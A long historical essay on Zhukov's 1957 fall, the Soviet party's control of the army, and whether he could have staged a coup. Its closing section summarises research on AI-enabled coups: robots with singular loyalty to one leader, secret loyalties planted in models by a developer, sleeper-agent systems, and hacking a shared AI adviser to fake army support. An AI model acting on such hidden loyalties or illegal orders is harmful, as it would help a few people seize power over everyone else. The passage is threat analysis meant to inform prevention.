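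Several marshals and the army newspaper had already called for more authority for commanders before February 1955. The political leaders had also been giving senior officers more standing within the party. CIA analysts studying the army in 1955 found that in February 1954, delegates to party congresses in the Soviet republics elected nine of the eleven district commanders concerned to their republics' bureaus, the highest party bodies there. As far as the analysts could tell, only four district commanders had held such a seat before. A political officer with a complaint about one of these commanders was now dealing with one of the republic's party leaders.

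A high-level defector told the CIA that Malenkov had begun this policy to bring the officers more firmly under party discipline. If so, the party was trying to control commanders by drawing them into its own leadership while also raising their authority over the troops. The army was also developing its sergeants as leaders. It planned to put some in charge of platoons, and its broadcasts had begun to praise good sergeants by name. Zhukov's demand in 1956 that political workers uphold the prestige of non-commissioned officers continued this policy. As a first deputy minister from March 1953, he may have influenced some of it, but he could not have given commanders seats in the republics' party bureaus.

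Kolkowicz, in *The Party's Control System in the Military*, wrote that Zhukov as minister tried to stress the commander's authority, and that Soviet party leaders knew well how disruptive it was to have several sources of authority in one unit. They therefore had their own reasons to go along with much of what Zhukov did. A CIA memorandum of July 1961 similarly concluded that Soviet leaders had kept to one-man command throughout, but that the political officers' authority to intervene had varied and had "slackened considerably" under Zhukov.

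### What the political officers lost

On paper, the clearest loss was the right of party meetings to criticise how a commander did his job. Zhukov's order removed this right without any basis in the party statutes, and in April 1957 the Central Committee approved a narrower ban on such criticism. His accusers therefore had a fairer complaint about the two years before that, when Zhukov had imposed a rule on party members that only the party had the right to make.

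The order probably took less from ordinary members than this suggests, because they had apparently seldom dared to criticise their commanders. The political officers lost more, since they had been more willing to challenge commanders, who could now cite the minister against them. This would explain why their authority weakened although they kept their posts and most of their formal duties.

Zhukov left the rest of the system largely in place. Political officers still reported to the section above them, which also chose them, and Zheltov could still go to the Central Committee. Zhukov threatened this arrangement only when he tried to remove Zheltov. None of his known orders affected the KGB's informers in the regiments, and his reported proposal to put military men in charge of the security services was not adopted.

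## Whether Zhukov could have turned the army on the leadership

Zhukov's orders had left the party's informers in their regiments, so those orders do not look like preparation for a coup. But at the closed October plenum, Suslov and Khrushchev said that he had secretly founded a school for saboteurs and wanted soldiers to head the security ministries, and Mikoyan brought up the remark about tanks. The accusers seldom made clear whether they were alleging that Zhukov wanted to seize power, that he had the means to do it, or that other officers would have supported him.

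### The sabotage school

According to the published transcript, Suslov accused Zhukov in his opening report to the plenum of deciding, without telling the Central Committee, to organise a school for saboteurs with more than two thousand students. The students would be men who had already done their military service. They would be well paid and would study for six or seven years, about twice as long as officers spent at a military academy. Only three people were supposed to know: Zhukov, Shtemenko as head of military intelligence, and General Khadzhi-Umar Mamsurov, whom Zhukov had picked to run the school.

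Mamsurov, who had organised sabotage behind enemy lines in the Spanish Civil War, revealed the plan. By Suslov's account, he thought it his duty as a Communist to inform the Central Committee. That account gives his motive but not when he came forward or whom he told. His report may have helped bring about Zhukov's dismissal, or it may only have supplied a charge after the leaders had decided to dismiss him. Mamsurov kept a senior post in military intelligence for years afterwards, while Shtemenko lost his.

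e-history.kz's *Marshal of Victory* (2017), a popular article on a Kazakhstani history website, summarises Zhukov's answer. The accusers called the school his personal reserve, which he could use against the party. Zhukov replied that it was no secret enterprise and that he had told Khrushchev about it in conversation. The article adds that Khrushchev could not refute this, but it cites no sources, and a failure to refute is not an admission. Still, Zhukov was speaking in front of Khrushchev and the whole committee, where he risked being caught in a lie. If he was telling the truth, he had not hidden the school from the party's leader. He had only failed to bring it before the Presidium.

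The army also had an ordinary use for such men. Since 1950 it had kept special-purpose companies to raid an enemy's rear in wartime, with Western nuclear weapons among their targets, and a defence minister could reasonably want to train them in one place. The secrecy is harder to explain, but Suslov may have exaggerated it. A school for two thousand men needs barracks, instructors, rations and a budget, and the officials who supplied these would have had to know something about it. So either more than three people knew, or the school still existed mostly on paper when Mamsurov came forward.

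The school would also have been poorly suited to a coup. Later Russian accounts place it at Tambov, some 400 kilometres south-east of Moscow, so its students would have needed aircraft or trains to reach the Kremlin. Its six-year course was too long for an urgent plot, though students who had already served could have fought well before finishing it. They would still have faced the KGB's Kremlin guards and the army divisions stationed around the capital. With or without the school, Zhukov would have needed those divisions to join him or at least stay in their barracks.

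The published resolution left out the school, and the leaders apparently did not tell ordinary party members about it. The CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter Concerning Removal of Zhukov as Minister of Defense* (1957) cites a Soviet source, whom the agency considered reliable, as saying that the Central Committee's full letter of 31 October about the dismissal was substantially the same as what the Soviet press had printed. The leaders may have been protecting a military secret, but if they had evidence of a planned coup, they chose not to use it to persuade the party members whose support they were seeking.

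### Viktor Suvorov's version

The best-known account of the school as part of a coup plot comes from Viktor Suvorov, the pen name of Vladimir Rezun, a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978. In his popular books, Zhukov is preparing to use the special troops to take power, but Khrushchev acts first.

Suvorov knew the service that trained these troops and may have heard older officers talk about the affair. But he was ten years old in 1957, and he has produced no order, plan or participant's statement that connects the school with an attack on the leadership. Most historians reject his more famous claim, that Stalin was about to attack Germany in 1941, because he builds large conclusions on selective evidence, and his account of Zhukov has the same weakness. The facts in Suslov's report are as consistent with an ordinary training school as with a plot. Historians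 such as Roberts, who thinks Zhukov had no political ambitions, have not adopted Suvorov's theory.

### The remark about tanks

Khrushchev gave the earliest known version of Zhukov's remark within days, at the June plenum. In that version, Zhukov was reassuring Presidium members who feared that tanks would follow the Central Committee's delegation. Abramova found that Khrushchev repeated the remark twice more at the plenum, and that the printed record omitted all three mentions.

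According to Mikoyan's recollection, published in 1996, the exchange took place at the entrance to the Kremlin's St George Hall, where Molotov taunted Zhukov as he walked past. In the version on e-history.kz, Khrushchev's opponents wanted to know whether they could use army units to settle the crisis in their favour, and Zhukov told them that no tank would move without him.

Zhukov uses nearly the same words each time, but he is reassuring frightened men in Khrushchev's version, answering a taunt in Mikoyan's, and refusing to help the conspirators in the website's. Khrushchev's version deserves the most weight because he told it almost at once, in front of people who had been there, when he had no reason to make Zhukov look dangerous. Speakers at the June plenum also recalled that Molotov had wagged a finger at Zhukov, who complained of being distrusted after forty years in uniform. His complaint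 sounds more like that of an offended officer than a threat.

Zhukov's remark that the tanks would not move without him is poor evidence that he could have led the army against the party. He could probably have kept the tanks in their sheds, because an officer who receives no order and does nothing runs little risk. To send them against the Kremlin, he would have needed a whole chain of generals and colonels, each willing to pass on an order for which he might be shot. In June, Zhukov's power to hold the army back was enough to help Khrushchev, because it denied Khrushchev's opponents the use of troops. Mikoyan was still right, when he brought up the remark in October, that the party should not depend on one man's goodwill.

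### Soldiers in charge of the security services

Suslov told the October plenum that Zhukov had recently proposed replacing the KGB chairman, Serov, and the interior minister, Nikolai Dudorov, with military men. Suslov presented this as evidence that Zhukov wanted unlimited power.

The accusation that would have mattered most to a coup was that Zhukov wanted his own men to head the KGB and the interior ministry. The KGB guarded the leaders and watched the army through its special departments, and the interior ministry had its own troops. In 1953 the Presidium could use the army against Beria because the army and the security police were under separate command. If Zhukov's men had run the KGB and the interior ministry, a threatened Presidium would have had no other armed force to call on, and the KGB's informers in the regiments would have been reporting to one of his nominees.

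The accusation is easier to believe about Serov than about Dudorov. Saburov, one of the anti-party group, told the June plenum that Zhukov had boasted he could knock Serov over in no time and would leave nothing of the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters. Saburov was fighting to keep his own position and had reason to discredit Zhukov, but Zhukov himself admitted that he had proposed Serov's removal. Dudorov was a party official whom Khrushchev had chosen. Zhukov had less obvious reason to want him out, since Dudorov had helped to establish Malenkov's part in Stalin's repressions, which Zhukov also wanted exposed.

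If Zhukov had been plotting to overthrow the party leaders, he would hardly have asked them to put a military man in charge of the security police, as he reportedly did. The proposal was bound to alarm them and needed their consent. He may have wanted to rid his officers of police informers, or to settle an old score with Serov, the KGB chairman. Whatever his motive, the leaders had good reason to refuse, because the arrangement would have been dangerous even if his intentions were good at first. When Khrushchev removed Serov from the KGB in December 1958, he did the reverse of what Zhukov had reportedly proposed and put a security policeman in charge of military intelligence.

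### The marshals' change of side

In June 1957 the senior commanders had acted together on Zhukov's side. Abramova found that Konev, Malinovsky, Yeremenko, Sokolovsky and Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded the Moscow Military District, all wrote to the Central Committee to express alarm and demand a plenum. At the plenum, Konev praised Zhukov for exposing the Anti-Party Group's bloody record and demanded, in the name of all the army's commanders, that its leading members lose their seats. The letters may have made Zhukov's following look larger than it was, because the commanders were asking for the party's own governing body to meet and were supporting Khrushchev as much as Zhukov.

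Four months later Konev, Malinovsky, Yeremenko and Sokolovsky all spoke against Zhukov. TIME noticed that *Pravda*'s list of accusers included some of his oldest and closest comrades. Several had old grievances or something to protect:

| Officer | His connection with Zhukov | What he may have had to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Malinovsky | Served under him as a first deputy minister | The ministry |
| Konev | Lost the Western Front to him in 1941 and raced him to Berlin in 1945 | Revenge, and more credit for the victory |
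| Rokossovsky | Had to hand him the front facing Berlin in November 1944 | Redress for an old slight |
| Sokolovsky | Worked closely with him in the war and in occupied Germany | Safety from falling with him |
| Timoshenko | Was defence commissar, and so his superior, in June 1941 | A smaller share of the blame for the army's unreadiness |
| Gorshkov | Took over the navy after Zhukov turned against his predecessor | The continued favour of the party leadership |

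The last column is inference, and some of these men may have believed what they said. Zhukov had treated many colleagues harshly, so even a marshal who was not a careerist could have thought the army would be better off without him. According to *The Fall of Zhukov*, Konev had envied him since Khalkhin-Gol in the late summer of 1939. Konev would probably have spoken against him whatever the charge. Sokolovsky's speech is more revealing, because foreign newspapers still considered him Zhukov's ally and expected him to fall next. He remained chief of the General Staff until 1960.

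Moskalenko had taken part in Beria's arrest, and in 1957 his district included the divisions nearest the Kremlin. In the fuller Russian text of his memoirs, Khrushchev recalled that Moskalenko attacked Zhukov with particular heat, and that Zhukov asked how Moskalenko could make such accusations after urging him more than once to take power. Khrushchev wrote that he kept Moskalenko in his post anyway.

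Khrushchev told this story while justifying the dismissal, and Zhukov, if he said it, was retaliating against an accuser. Moskalenko may also have been flattering his minister or complaining over a drink. But if the story is true, Moskalenko, the general Zhukov would have needed most, had encouraged him to seize power, and Zhukov had not done it. When the party turned on Zhukov, Moskalenko was among the first to denounce him.

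### The reaction in the army

In November 1957 Deutscher was certain that the insult to Zhukov had angered his many followers among the officers, and he wondered whether they could fight back. The CIA was also watching for a reaction, and two days after the dismissal it circulated the report *Soviet Officer Reaction to Removal of Zhukov as Defense Minister* (1957). When its analysts reviewed the affair in 1959, however, they could identify only one act of open defiance, the district commander's refusal to return from holiday, and they knew of no unit that had left its barracks to support Zhukov.

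The officers' public approval does not prove that they were glad to see Zhukov go. Party meetings in every military district endorsed his dismissal, but the men voted in front of their political officers, after the Central Committee had already decided. An officer who admired Zhukov had nothing to gain by voting against the resolution. The coldness towards Konev at the November reception suggests that some senior men disliked how the party had removed him.

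Less is known about what ordinary soldiers thought. Most conscripts in 1957 had been children when the war ended. Many had grown up with Zhukov as its hero, but they now knew him as the minister behind the strict discipline in their barracks, which the army eased after he fell. Some soldiers may have felt both regret and relief at his removal. Neither feeling would have led a conscript to take up arms without an order from his officers, and the officers did not give one.

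### Coups as coordination problems

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this kind of behaviour in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups based on a worldwide record of attempts and interviews with participants in Ghana. Singh argues that most officers care above all about ending up on the winning side and not fighting other units of their own army. Each therefore tries to guess what the rest will do, and the coup succeeds if enough of them come to expect that it will. He rejects the common ideas that the side with the stronger force wins, as in a battle, and that officers back whichever side they prefer, as in an election.

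A colonel ordered to take his regiment into the capital and surround the government is safest obeying if he expects the other regiments to obey similar orders. If he expects them to stay put, obeying would mean leading his men into a hopeless fight and facing a firing squad himself. His decision depends less on his opinion of the general who gave the order than on his guess about the other colonels, who are also guessing about him. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They seize the radio station and announce that the armed forces are united behind them, hoping that officers will believe it and join them.

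On this account, Zhukov's popularity would have helped him much less than his accusers feared. The crowds that cheered him in Leningrad commanded no troops, so his fame could have helped him only if officers expected other officers to follow him because of it. The most famous of those officers were marshals with victories of their own, and some of them thought he had taken credit for those victories.

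Zhukov's office was a more serious asset than his popularity. Singh finds that coups led by the most senior officers succeed much more often than those led by colonels or sergeants, because top officers can call meetings, issue orders through the normal chain of command and speak in the army's name. As minister, Zhukov could have summoned the district commanders to Moscow on any pretext and told them the matter was settled. Each would then have had to decide, in front of the others, whether to object. A popular general without the ministry could not have done this, so Khrushchev had some reason to worry about Zhukov in office.

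A move against the leadership would have depended on secrecy until the last moment. Zhukov would have had to approach some commanders beforehand, and each of them could have protected himself, and perhaps earned a promotion, by going to the party first. Political officers and KGB informers made secrecy even harder to keep, because an officer who said nothing about such an approach could not be sure that nobody else had heard it. Zhukov had little reason to count on silence. By Suslov's account, three men knew about the sabotage school, and one of them, Mamsurov, told the Central Committee about it even though it had a legitimate military purpose.

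Soviet officers could sometimes act together in secret. In 1953 Moskalenko and a handful of others entered the Kremlin with hidden weapons and arrested Beria, one of the most powerful men in the country. But most of the Presidium had asked them to do it, so they could expect the rest of the army to accept the result. A defence minister acting for one side of a divided Presidium might have had similar cover. Zhukov was close to that position in June 1957, and acting for one side was probably the most dangerous use he could have made of his power. Even then, if Brown is right about Furtseva, civilians rallied much of the support that saved Khrushchev.

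An officer deciding whether to back Zhukov had to guess what other officers would do, and in October the leaders used this against Zhukov. While he was abroad, the party's letter and closed meetings with commanders showed officers that their colleagues were siding with the party before he could speak to any of them. The Central Committee met two days after his return. It had the support of about sixty senior officers, by e-history.kz's count. By then, an officer who might have backed Zhukov had good evidence that he would be alone in doing so.

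A later Soviet defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, did try to take power. In August 1991 he joined the KGB chairman, the interior minister and other officials in an attempt to depose President Mikhail Gorbachev. Between them they held the posts that Zhukov had supposedly wanted to give to soldiers, and they sent tanks into Moscow. The attempt collapsed in three days. In his book, Singh attributes the failure largely to the plotters' inability to convince the armed forces that they had already won. Soviet television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from on top of a tank. Zhukov would have had an easier time in some respects, because the Soviet Union of 1957 had no such opposition or television coverage. But he would have had to act without the KGB and against a party leadership that was still sure of itself.

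Zhukov could probably have kept the army out of a quarrel among the leaders, and could perhaps have decided one by backing a side that already had some claim to legitimacy. There is no good evidence that he could have overthrown the leadership as a whole. He had no known group of officers committed to him, and the general who commanded the Moscow garrison denounced him.

This evidence does not show whether Zhukov wanted to take power. The marshals' speeches and the quiet in the barracks are consistent both with his never having thought of a coup and with the party having moved after he began to sound officers out but before he was ready. In the second case, any commander who had listened to him would have had the strongest reason to denounce him. The question on e-history.kz of why Zhukov did not take power in June if he wanted it does not settle the matter either, because he was gaining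 more then by helping Khrushchev than he could have hoped to gain by force.

The only direct evidence of Zhukov's intent is what he did and said, and it is thin. He put his proposal about the security ministries to the people it would have endangered. He went abroad for three weeks in October, leaving deputies who disliked him in charge of his ministry. When he came home, he drove to the Kremlin and accepted his dismissal. A plotter would probably have been more careful, but Zhukov might have grown so confident that summer that he no longer thought he needed to be.

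## What restoring the Main Political Directorate achieved

No general resisted Zhukov's dismissal by force, so the party leaders could spend the next year changing the rules under which he had quarrelled with Zheltov. They changed who sat on the military councils, what officers studied, and what a party meeting could do to a commander. They also removed the Main Political Directorate from the defence minister's control. Most of these changes lasted, but by the end of 1958 the leaders had taken back much of the power that party meetings had gained over commanders.

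### The directorate and its chief

The directorate's new title of October 1957 no longer mentioned the Defence Ministry. CIA analysts had inferred from official lists of the military leadership that the directorate's status had not changed, but such lists show an officer's rank and little about who can give him orders.

By late 1964 the directorate's chief answered only to the Central Committee and no longer took orders from the defense minister, according to *The Military and the Succession Problem in the USSR*, an essay Halpern wrote for the CIA just after Khrushchev's fall. The chief still had to inform the minister about political conditions among the troops, and he could sign political directives alone or jointly with the minister. Halpern dated the change to Zhukov's removal, though it may have come later. Under this arrangement, no minister could credibly threaten to fire the party's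 chief representative in the army, as Zhukov had reportedly done.

CIA analysts thought the ministry had probably also obeyed the order to give the chief a seat on its highest military council, because the party had made a similar change in the military districts. Until then, one senior political general sat on a district's military council and another ran its political directorate. The party merged the two posts, so the general who ran the district's political staff now also took part in its main military decisions. The first officer known to have held both posts was Lieutenant General Aleksandrov, in Kiev on 30 October 1957.

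The merger put at least half of these generals out of a job. In the year after Zhukov's fall, the analysts noticed that an unusually large number of leading political officers lost their posts without receiving new ones. Some may have been Zhukov's supporters, but the reorganisation is enough to explain most of the departures without a purge. Many military districts also got new commanders, mostly for ordinary reasons. The commander in Siberia died, and Marshal Andrei Grechko's return from Germany to lead the ground forces set off a chain of transfers.

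In January 1958 Golikov replaced Zheltov as head of the directorate. Golikov had commanded fronts in the war and had been heading the academy of the armoured forces. CIA analysts suggested that Zheltov was unpopular with officers, or that the leaders wanted to show that they were not purging career soldiers. The analysts also thought that Golikov could carry out the new policy without losing the officers' respect. He had done political work in the 1920s, but his appointment was still a concession to the officers, who would now hear the party's demands from a man who had led troops in battle.

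The leaders could have gone further and abolished the political officers, leaving their work to the unit party organisations, as they had in the transport ministries and the ordinary police after the 1956 party congress. Zhukov had asked that year for fewer political officers and more active party organisations, so abolition would have been an extreme version of his own proposal.

The party's leaders also kept appointments separate from political work. The department that Zheltov moved to supervised the list of military posts that needed party approval, while the directorate taught and watched the officers who held them. CIA analysts argued in 1980 that the leaders wanted several independent checks on the army. The separation was less strict in practice, because officers moved between the two bodies. One man who worked in the department in 1968 was running the Northern Fleet's political directorate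 by 1976.

### More political theory

The leaders quickly reversed Zhukov's shift towards military subjects in political lessons. On 10 January 1958 Major General Mironov, the directorate's head of propaganda, announced in *Red Star* that instruction would now emphasise political themes and that attendance was compulsory. The directorate had already promised to more than double officers' lectures on theory.

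More lectures did not necessarily produce more convinced soldiers. According to the CIA, Soviet officials were still complaining in 1980 that political instruction had failed to stop disciplinary problems from growing. The agency thought the directorate could find no better answer than heavy instruction in Marxism-Leninism, which had probably left many young soldiers numb to the subject. This was an outside judgement, but the officials' complaints are consistent with it.

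### A reprimand for poor shooting

In January and February 1958, party conferences met in every military district and fleet to discuss how commanders and political officers should work together. Under the recommended procedure, a political officer who saw a fault in training or discipline would point it out to the commander and suggest a remedy, and the two would act together. The political officer would also hold party meetings to collect members' ideas, and the commander would attend and accept justified criticism. The leaders said this would not weaken one-man command.

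At first, the press criticised political officers more sharply than commanders. On 18 February *Soviet Fleet* mocked "dry-land political workers" who had never been up a gangplank, though it also blamed captains who neglected their sailors' political education. CIA analysts took the criticism of political officers as a warning to them not to treat Zhukov's fall as permission to push commanders around.

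In many companies and battalions, party bureaus summoned commanders to report on their units and criticised them on the principle that all Communists were equal. On 24 May *Red Star* described a bureau that had heard a company commander's report on gunnery practice and then reprimanded him, with a note on his record. The party's reading of October 1957 had allowed members to criticise a commander for poor results, but this bureau went further and punished him.

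CIA analysts attributed the excesses partly to soldiers and junior officers taking revenge for the harsh discipline of Zhukov's years, and partly to others acting for political officers who wanted to attack a commander. A political officer could not discipline a commander himself, but he nominated the party secretary and could guide the meeting that did.

Some party officials objected early. On 7 March 1958, less than five months after Zhukov's removal, a major who served as a regiment's party secretary complained in print about party bureaus that demanded general reports from commanders. He argued that this encroached on commanders' orders, which the Central Committee's Instructions of April 1957 had put beyond criticism. Zhukov had probably requested the rule against criticizing orders.

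### The correction of 1958

On 18 May *Red Star* criticised party organisations that had gone too far. When it described the gunnery reprimand six days later, it was probably presenting the case as a mistake. That summer the chief political officers of several districts wrote articles telling party organisations not to take over the commander's job. They also criticised commanders who pulled rank on party secretaries or refused to accept justified criticism.

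The Central Committee then revised the Instructions. A unit party organisation could now discipline any of its members except the commander and his political officer for party offences. The leaders also issued new regulations for the political organs, the military councils, the Komsomol and the army's party schools, including courses for generals and admirals. According to a 1961 CIA memorandum, in October 1958 the Central Committee sent the services further instructions on one-man command. The government did not publish the full texts, so Western analysts had to work from press extracts.

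By that autumn, official doctrine held that political work should improve discipline, strengthen one-man command and ensure that units completed their combat training. Zhukov and Zheltov had set almost the same aims in their joint directive of March 1956.

The party had not accepted Zhukov's whole position, however. Under the rules in force in 1964, as Halpern described them, a member could criticise anyone of any rank at a party meeting, but not a commander's orders and instructions. This was essentially the rule of April 1957, which protected commanders less than Zhukov had wanted, and the leaders never gave him or his successors more. Halpern thought the party had restored Zhukov's ban on criticising a commander's service activities, perhaps as early as 1958, but this does not fit his own account of the 1964 rules.

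The party leaders again let commanders run their regiments without justifying their orders to party meetings, but they left the minister no hope of controlling the directorate. This supports the view that Zhukov's attempt to control Zheltov alarmed them more than his protection of commanders did. It does not rule out personal fear of Zhukov, because leaders who feared him would also have thought these concessions safe once he had gone.

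Golikov and Malinovsky hoped to end the friction between commanders and political officers by having them exchange posts. In August 1958 Golikov wrote in *Pravda* that the party should systematically give commanders political work and political workers command posts. Malinovsky repeated the idea in *Red Star* that November. CIA analysts saw a risk for the party because commanders far outnumbered political officers. The exchange might turn political officers into ordinary soldiers who sympathised with the commanders they were supposed to watch. If it fully succeeded, the party would no longer need separate political officers. Halpern found in 1964 that exchanges and cross-training had improved relations between the two groups, but the separate political hierarchy survived.

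### Party groups in the companies

The party did extend its reach into companies and similar units, where its hold grew tighter than it had been when Zhukov became defence minister. According to figures that Halpern took from General Kalashnik of the directorate, the share of these units with a party organisation or group rose from 40 per cent in 1958 to 93 per cent by 1963. By 1980, according to the CIA, companies also had political officers again.

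The new party groups appear in JPRS's *Selected Soviet Military Translations* (1960), a collection of Soviet press articles translated for the American government. Captain Lesnikov, who commanded a tank company in the Carpathian Military District, told *Red Star* that his unit had no expert drivers two years earlier and now had three. Its crews' shooting had once been only satisfactory, but more than half of the gunners were now rated outstanding. He gave most of the credit to the company's party group, formed after the October plenum.

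A captain speaking to the army newspaper at a party conference could hardly have credited anything but the party group, so his story is weak evidence that such groups improved shooting. It does show what the party now wanted from them. In 1958 a party bureau had punished a company commander for bad gunnery, and two years later *Red Star* was praising a party group for helping its commander train better gunners.

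Speakers at the Belorussian district's conference made similar demands. They praised a party bureau that studied combat training every day and helped the commander with it. Many commanders and their political deputies had won seats on the bureaus, which gave them influence over the bodies that might criticise them. But delegates could still embarrass a harsh officer in public, and they named one who had given his subordinates a total of 50 days' arrest in a single day.

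By 1980 a regiment's commander and political officer had a fairly settled division of work. The political officer organised the political lessons, while the commander signed the daily orders for them and was responsible for their effectiveness. CIA analysts believed that both sides had come to accept depending on each other. Zhukov might well have accepted this too, provided that the political officer did not interfere in training.

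The military councils were harder to reconcile with one-man command. According to Halpern, a district's council could decide administrative as well as political matters by majority vote, which kept something of the old commissar system. He thought a June 1964 article by General Kurochkin, which stressed the importance of one-man command in modern battle, might be part of an effort to weaken the councils' control. The 1980 study describes councils that debated policy and sometimes decided it, while the commander issued the orders and ran daily affairs.

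The directorate could put a party group in almost every company, but these controls did not stop senior officers from arguing with Khrushchev. Marshal Chuikov, then commander of the ground forces, publicly opposed the troop cut that Khrushchev proposed in December 1963. Aleksey Yepishev, whom Khrushchev had chosen to head the directorate in 1962, was either unable or unwilling to prevent this.

### Defence ministers and the Presidium

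For more than fifteen years after Zhukov's fall, no defence minister was a full member of the party's top decision-making body. Grechko succeeded Malinovsky in 1967 but did not join the Politburo until April 1973, together with Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman.

The published resolution of 1957 contains no rule barring defence ministers from the Presidium, and the Central Committee expelled Zhukov for reasons that concerned him alone. The leaders might have agreed on a ban in private, but this gap can be explained without one. Leaving Malinovsky out restored the custom from before June 1957. Gromyko, foreign minister from February 1957, also had no full seat until 1973, although nobody suspected him of wanting to lead a coup.

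The custom soon returned. When Grechko died in 1976, the ministry went to Dmitry Ustinov, a civilian who had managed the arms industry for decades. Zhukov and Grechko were the only career soldiers to hold a full seat on the Politburo.

Malinovsky was not a member of the Presidium and so had no vote there, but he kept some influence. He and the other senior commanders met in the Higher Military Council, which Khrushchev chaired. Halpern thought that after 1957 the council had probably become the army's most important means of influencing policy, and that officers there often went beyond giving advice to argue their own case.

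### October 1964

In October 1964 Khrushchev again faced a majority of the Presidium that wanted to remove him. This time he had almost none of the support that had saved him in 1957.

| | June 1957 | October 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidium | Seven of its eleven full members against him | Nearly all against him, with only Mikoyan arguing that he should keep a post |
| Central Committee | Most members for him | Ready to dismiss him |
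| Defence minister | Zhukov, who helped him | Malinovsky, who did not |
| KGB chairman | Serov, who helped him | Vladimir Semichastny, who was one of the plotters |
| Khrushchev himself | In Moscow | On holiday by the Black Sea |

Halpern, writing within weeks of Khrushchev's overthrow, had no direct evidence that the army had helped. He concluded that the plotters had told Malinovsky and other key commanders in advance, and that the commanders had promised not to act on Khrushchev's behalf. He pointed to newspaper articles of 14 October, the day Khrushchev fell. Marshal Biryuzov, by then chief of the General Staff, praised Khrushchev's part in liberating Ukraine during the war, while Marshal Konev wrote about the same campaign in *Pravda* without mentioning him. Konev may have known what was coming, or he may have disliked Khrushchev, who had once pushed him aside.

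The commanders had reasons to accept Khrushchev's removal. He had cut the armed forces, favoured missiles over conventional weapons and mishandled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in the autumn of 1964 he was trying to move resources towards consumer goods. His successors quickly announced that defence would keep its share of investment. Halpern called this a reward for the army's neutrality, though the new leaders may also have preferred the policy themselves.

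Semichastny later said that he replaced Khrushchev's guards with men he trusted and met Khrushchev at the airport on his return to Moscow. He also said he told the KGB officers who watched the Moscow Military District to report any unusual troop movements to him at once. Malinovsky learned of the plan only shortly beforehand and agreed to it. Semichastny had no reason to play down his own role, but his account fits Halpern's reconstruction.

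The KGB's surveillance of the army thus helped the men who were overthrowing the party's leader. Aleksandr Shelepin, another of the plotters, headed a party and state committee that could inspect almost any military installation unannounced. Yepishev still headed the Main Political Directorate in 1980, sixteen years after the man who had appointed him fell. The party's controls over the army were strong only while its leaders agreed. Halpern made the same point about the officers' loyalty to the party. He thought it was nearly beyond question but of little help when officers had to choose between party leaders.

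Halpern believed that Khrushchev would probably have survived if the military had sided with him. This suggests that dismissing Zhukov had deprived Khrushchev of a protector, especially if Abramova is right that Zhukov played the key role in June 1957. But in 1957 the Central Committee supported Khrushchev, and Zhukov only had to help gain time and bring its members to Moscow. In 1964 the members who came to Moscow were ready to vote Khrushchev out. A loyal defence minister could have saved him only by using troops against the Presidium, the Central Committee and the KGB, which is close to what the party had accused Zhukov of being willing to do.

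We also cannot assume that Zhukov would have stayed loyal. As minister he would have had to defend the troop cuts to his officers, as Malinovsky did, and he had been less willing than Malinovsky to accept other people's decisions about the army.

Khrushchev had also lost civilians who had helped him, including Furtseva. Ignatov, who had led the Central Committee's delegation in 1957, lost his seat in the Presidium in 1961 and was working for the plotters by 1964. That September, Ignatov's former bodyguard warned Khrushchev's son Sergei about the plot. Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it but went on holiday. Khrushchev probably needed allies in the Central Committee more than he needed Zhukov.

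### Comparisons with other countries

The Soviet army did not try to seize power in the three decades after 1957, but the restored directorate may not be the reason. The army had not tried before 1957 either, although the party's controls had varied between strict and loose. Because the outcome was the same under both, the Soviet case alone cannot show which controls mattered.

Rulers use various measures, known as coup-proofing, to make it harder for their own forces to overthrow them. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied one such measure, the creation of rival armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as presidential guards, militarised police and militias. Her data covered the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had set up rival forces, but these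 forces did not clearly deter officers from trying. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, because officers resented the competition and feared losing more to it.

These findings apply better to Stalin's Soviet Union than to Khrushchev's. The security police had large forces until Beria's fall, when his colleagues began to break them up. Halpern noted that the party later gave the KGB the border troops but did not rebuild it into a rival of the army, and he thought army units in Moscow could quickly have overwhelmed the KGB. After 1957 the party relied mainly on political officers and informers, who might expose a plot early but could do little to stop regiments already on the move. De Bruin's figures on rival forces are therefore weak evidence of whether the directorate worked. They do suggest that Khrushchev was wise not to create a new party army after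 Zhukov's fall, since officers already angry about cuts might have seen it as a threat.

Other communist countries give examples on both sides. Surveillance worked as intended in Bulgaria in April 1965, when the security service arrested a group of plotters, including the commandant of the Sofia garrison, before they could move against the party leader, Todor Zhivkov. In Poland, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had headed the army's political directorate from 1960 to 1965, became prime minister and then party leader in 1981, and imposed martial law that December.

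## What the case implies for automated forces with few controllers

The Soviet party controlled its army through people. Political officers wrote reports, informers listened in the barracks, and marshals denounced their minister at the plenum. A plotter would also have needed people, for example to drive the tanks. He might need very few in an automated force, meaning an armed or security force in which AI systems and machines do most of the work that soldiers, who can refuse orders, do now. No country has such a force yet, but armies already give some of this work to machines, and some researchers have asked what would stop a coup if such a force existed.

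### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that sufficiently advanced AI could remove one of history's most important checks on power, people's reluctance to follow illegal orders. Even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run their ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse.

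The simplest way to seize power would be for a head of state or a general to replace soldiers with machines that follow only his orders. The authors call this singular loyalty. It could come about without a plot. In one of their scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

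A developer could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until the person it really serves calls on it. "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to do this. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, he could have them alter the next generation without any employee knowing. Each generation could then alter the one after it, until an army bought a compromised system. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but the paper concedes that today's models deceive only in basic ways that are easy to detect.

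Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or break into an army's machines. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the conspirators hack it to tell all the officers at once that the coup already has the army's support. This would exploit their guesses about one another, which on Singh's account determine whether a coup succeeds.

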